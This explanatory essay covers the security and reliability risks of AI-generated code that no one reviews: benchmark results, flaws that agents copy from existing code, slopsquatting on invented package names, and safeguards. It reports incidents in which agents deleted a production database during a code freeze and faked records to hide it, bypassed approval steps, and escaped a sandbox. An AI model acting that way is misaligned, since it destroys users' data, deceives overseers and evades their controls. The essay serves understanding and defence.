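Much of the code that runs without human review runs only once, while an agent works. A short script that counts the rows in a file is typical, and so are the Python generators that Opus 4.6 wrote to produce Brainfuck. Nobody reads such scripts, and reading them would often take longer than the task is worth. If a script crashes, the agent gets the error message and can try again, but if it runs and prints a wrong number, only the agent can notice. The environment limits other damage, because a script can't delete files or use passwords it can't reach.

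Code that a team merges into a product without reading it goes through more checks. The compiler, the tests and perhaps an AI reviewer can all reject it, and after release, monitoring or a user's complaint can reveal a fault. A faulty change may do no harm for months, which gives these checks time to work but also gives attackers time to find the fault.

A command to a live system, such as one that deletes a table of customers from a company's database, takes effect at once. Only missing permissions or a request for confirmation can stop it from running. Once it has run, somebody has to restore the data from a backup, if there is one.

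### Working code with security holes

Functional tests check what users should be able to do, so code that no one has reviewed can pass all of them and still let an attacker in. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of web applications, with 392 tasks that paired 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. It ran functional tests and security attacks on the code, and found that even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

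*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that add features to existing projects. Vibe coding means describing the software you want and barely looking at the code. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, each built around a past fix to a security flaw. Zhao and colleagues went back to the version before the fix, removed the flawed feature and asked an agent to write it from a description that doesn't mention the risk. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure.

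SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved more tasks than any other agent. Its code worked in 57.0% of all tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions had a security flaw. One task concerned the function that checks passwords in Django. The secure version takes about equally long whether or not an account has a usable password, because it runs a fake check when there is no password to compare. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Logging in works normally, but an attacker can time the responses and work out which usernames exist.

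Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had already got wrong, so the 79% doesn't estimate how often agents write insecure code in general or show that agents are worse than people. The models are also from 2025. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives more recent figures, from 48 tasks that Claude Code attempted with Sonnet 5.5 in five separate sessions each. The table combines these figures with the SusVibes results for different instructions.

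| Test | Model and system | Instruction | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | general reminder about security | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | first pick the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | avoid the weakness named in the prompt | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| 48 tasks | Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | check that the code works | 94.2 | 86.7 |
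| 48 tasks | Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | make it work and make it secure | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| 48 tasks | Sonnet 5.5, SecGent | the paper's own method, with self-evaluation | 93.3 | 93.3 |

With Sonnet 5.5, only about 8% of the working solutions were insecure. The model is much newer, but the tasks differ too, and those in SusVibes come from projects that average 236,000 lines. We can't tell from the two tests how much of the improvement is due to the model.

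In both tests, asking for security made some code safer and broke other code. More attempts didn't help much either. With the plain instruction, Sonnet 5.5 wrote a working and secure program at least once in five sessions for 42 of the 48 tasks (87.5%). Its average success rate in a single session was already 86.7%. Nearly all its failures came from the same six tasks, so a team that samples several solutions would tend to get the same kinds of security hole repeatedly.

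### Flaws that agents copy

An agent reads the surrounding project before it writes, and that project may contain flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such flaws spread to the code an agent writes. They chose 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a memory error, such as reading past the end of a block of data. They removed the code there and asked an agent to write it again.

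Every task came in two versions with the same instructions. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check, and in the other it mostly did not. To test each solution, Sun and colleagues built the project and ran an input known to trigger the original error. A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and the error did not come back.

All five agents, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%. These tasks show the effect at its strongest, because each project contained code that closely resembled the missing code.

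The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need to read the other code. In 96 further tasks, three of the agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished, unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

Telling the agents to follow the existing style strengthened both effects. Warning them not to carry over bugs from existing code weakened both compared with the style instruction, so the agents also benefited less from good examples. They seem to have relied less on the old code overall, without getting much better at judging which parts to trust.

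Unread code is more of a problem than its own flaws would suggest, because later agents can copy those flaws. If a team merges code that lacks a safety check, for example, adding the check in one place doesn't fix the copies.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name a package that nobody has published. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right name. But anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads, so an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name.

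In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, the attacker asks a model many programming questions, notes which of the packages it recommends don't exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. Later, somebody asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, whose code can run as soon as the installation starts. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or the model developer's systems.

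Attackers can exploit invented package names only if models repeat them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. To test repetition, they reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each (IT Brew, 2025). Of the invented names, 43% appeared in every rerun, which makes them easy for an attacker to predict.

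Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, close to the rates for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model in the group, no longer stood out from the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, among others, so an attacker who could register one of these would reach the customers of several companies at once.

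Such counts are easy to inflate. For example, Python programmers install a package called Pillow but refer to it in their code as PIL, and a careless count includes PIL as an invented name. Churilov's earlier versions made this mistake. Correcting it, and checking every name against the live registries instead of an old list, lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from models that run on a user's own computer, but about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. A classifier had flagged these based on their descriptions, which is weaker evidence than a missing package.

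Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers in Churilov's test contained an invented package name. If the rate is 3% and answers are independent, someone who takes code from 100 answers has a 95% chance of getting at least one invented name. The chance that an attacker has registered a package under that name is far lower. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in one. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

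People install software packages whose names models have invented. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which is not the real tool's package name. He published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The name clearly drew traffic, though some of the downloads may have been automated copying.

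Models invent fewer packages when they are given information about real ones as they write. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), such retrieval lowered the share of Python packages that were invented from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models that included some very small ones. Churilov's models had no such help, so an agent that searches the registry may do better. But checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has published one under the invented name. A company is safer with a list of packages that someone has already approved. The list matters most for agents that install packages as they work, because no person sees the name and the malicious code gets whatever access the agent has.

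### Incidents in live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build applications by describing them. According to The Stack, the agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. It also generated fake user records that obscured the loss. Lemkin reportedly restored the data by hand within a couple of hours, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the incident unacceptable.

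The agent could delete the database because the freeze hadn't removed its permission to delete data, and nothing required a person to confirm the command first. Better code would not have helped, because the command worked correctly.

The Stack describes a similar case at Amazon later that year. Kiro, the company's coding agent, bypassed approval steps, deleted a production environment and began rebuilding it, which took down a cost-tracking service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error and said an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions.

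Amazon's retail outages of March 2026 are harder to explain because the accounts conflict. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped shoppers checking out. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was later deleted. Tom's Hardware adds that the notes listed new uses of AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established", and that Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to an erroneous code deployment.

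Amazon disputes the link. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user's error spread further than they should have. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

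If so, "unrelated to AI" means AI did not write the faulty code. An engineer still acted on a wrong answer from an agent, and probably had no quick way to see how old the answer's source was. According to Amazon, the missing check was one that limits how far a single mistake can spread. The public evidence doesn't settle whether generated code contributed to the other incidents.

In another case the application itself was at fault. Lovable is a service that generates websites from descriptions. According to CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, sites it generated up to April 2025 could have database rules so weak that a stranger could read or change the data without logging in. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that customers are responsible for protecting their own application's data. But many customers use the service because they can't write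 or judge such rules themselves, and a site with this fault works normally for its owner, so a check by the service before publication would be more realistic.

### Why people read less of the code

Reading every change would prevent some of these failures, but agents produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

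If each developer had kept spending the same number of hours on review, each pull request would have received 1/2.09, or 48%, of its previous review time. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the review time per changed line would have fallen to roughly 27% of its previous level.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how the company coped.

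| Share of pull requests | Before (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| human approval without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| an automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |

People wrote comments on more pull requests than before because the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because the unreviewed share also grew, from 11% to 32%.

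Quality did not drop suddenly. The merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. These are weak signs of safety, because a merge rate means less once approval is automatic, and security holes aren't reverted until someone finds them. Bug fixes grew an estimated 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for pull requests in general, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones made with AI. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains.

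Open-source projects show a similar trend. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public repositories for AI research and development, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30% for "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents. Changes with signs of AI use got fewer reviews than others overall, but the difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The gap therefore has more to do with who submits the changes than with how reviewers treat AI code.

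When people do review generated code, they take longer. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for the size of the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, but He and colleagues saw no increase in rounds at their company.

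Human review was never a complete safeguard either. To build SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues started from more than 20,000 fixes for security flaws in open-source projects. All of those flaws had got into the code despite any review it received. This shows that reviewers miss flaws, but not how often, because nobody counts the flaws they stop. Reviewers also disagree, as METR's maintainers did about human fixes that their projects had already merged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests passed with a silent approval, which may follow a careful reading or none.

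### What each safeguard catches

Since people can't read everything, software teams rely on other protections, and each works against a different kind of error.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | damage outside the environment where the code runs | wrong results, and flaws in code that later goes into a product |
| Least privilege | actions that the task doesn't require | misuse of access that the task does require |
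| Static analysis | known dangerous patterns in the text of the code | missing rules, timing leaks, misunderstood requirements |
| AI review | some flaws of familiar kinds | much wrong code |
| Staged release | frequent and visible failures | rare failures, silent leaks, commands on shared data |
| Rollback and backups | bad versions and deleted data, after the event | anything that has left the system |

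Isolated execution suits scripts that an agent runs once. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment with its own files and little or no access to networks and passwords, so a destructive script damages only the sandbox. The sandbox itself also needs testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation also weakens as the agent becomes more useful, because installing a package or calling a company's internal service requires access outside the sandbox.

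Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. This safeguard would have made the most difference in the Replit and Kiro cases, because an agent that can read a live database but not change it can't delete it by mistake. It also doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But an agent whose job is to update prices needs permission to change them, and can set a wrong one. Actions like these need a limit on the size of the change or confirmation from a person.

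Static analysis searches the text of a program for dangerous patterns without running it. It works well for errors that look alike wherever they occur, such as a password written into the code or a database query built from raw user input. It is fast enough to check every change, including those no person reads. It would have trouble with the Django password function, where the dangerous line is an ordinary early return, and with programs that lack a needed rule about who may see what.

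AI reviewers can in principle notice such things because they consider what the code is for, and they now review most of the changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models did little better than chance at separating correct code from wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of them, but it accepted 77.0% of the wrong code and 92.2% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra was far stricter but no better at telling the two apart, accepting 40.4% of the wrong code and 41.6% of the correct code.

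Such a reviewer adds little. If half of all changes are correct, the formula for weak tests gives a 54% chance that a change accepted by Opus 5.5 is correct, and a 51% chance for one accepted by GPT-6 Astra.

More encouragingly, Sun and colleagues found that agents asked to review their own insecure solutions for bugs identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. However, memory errors are a familiar kind of flaw, and the agents reviewed only insecure solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have raised a false alarm about sound code. Asking agents to review new code seems worthwhile because it takes little effort, as long as nobody treats an approval as evidence that the code is correct.

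AI review does not seem to have relieved human reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a developer survey with interviews, found no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume of code to review. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to read.

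In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small group of users first and monitor it for faults. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers get a change that breaks the checkout, and monitoring stops it after an hour. This does 1/600 of the damage of a six-hour failure for all customers. Staged release depends on detecting faults early. An error that affects one purchase in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 purchases. Monitoring may never detect a data leak, and a command that deletes a shared database affects every customer, even if only a few have the new version.

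### Which errors can be undone

Rollback returns a system to an earlier version, and it usually works well for code. A team can revert a faulty merged change before release without affecting users. After release, reverting the change stops further harm but doesn't undo earlier losses, such as orders that a shop missed while the fault was live. Reverting gets harder when later changes depend on the faulty one, or when agents have copied the flaw elsewhere.

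Deleted data can be restored if there is a backup that the agent could not also delete. Anything users entered after the last backup is lost unless the system also logs every change. Wrong data is often worse than missing data, because nobody has a reason to restore a table full of plausible fake records, and newer backups gradually fill with the same errors.

A team can't recall customer records that a stranger has copied from a badly protected site, messages an agent has sent, or most payments. It can replace a stolen password so that the thief can't use it again. Removing a malicious package doesn't recover the passwords it collected during installation, so the team has to replace every password the package could reach.

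When people don't have time to review everything, they should start with actions that a rollback can't undo, even if the code is only one line long. A short change to the rules for reading a customer database deserves more review time than a thousand lines that draw charts, and a command that deletes data or sends it elsewhere should wait for a person's approval.
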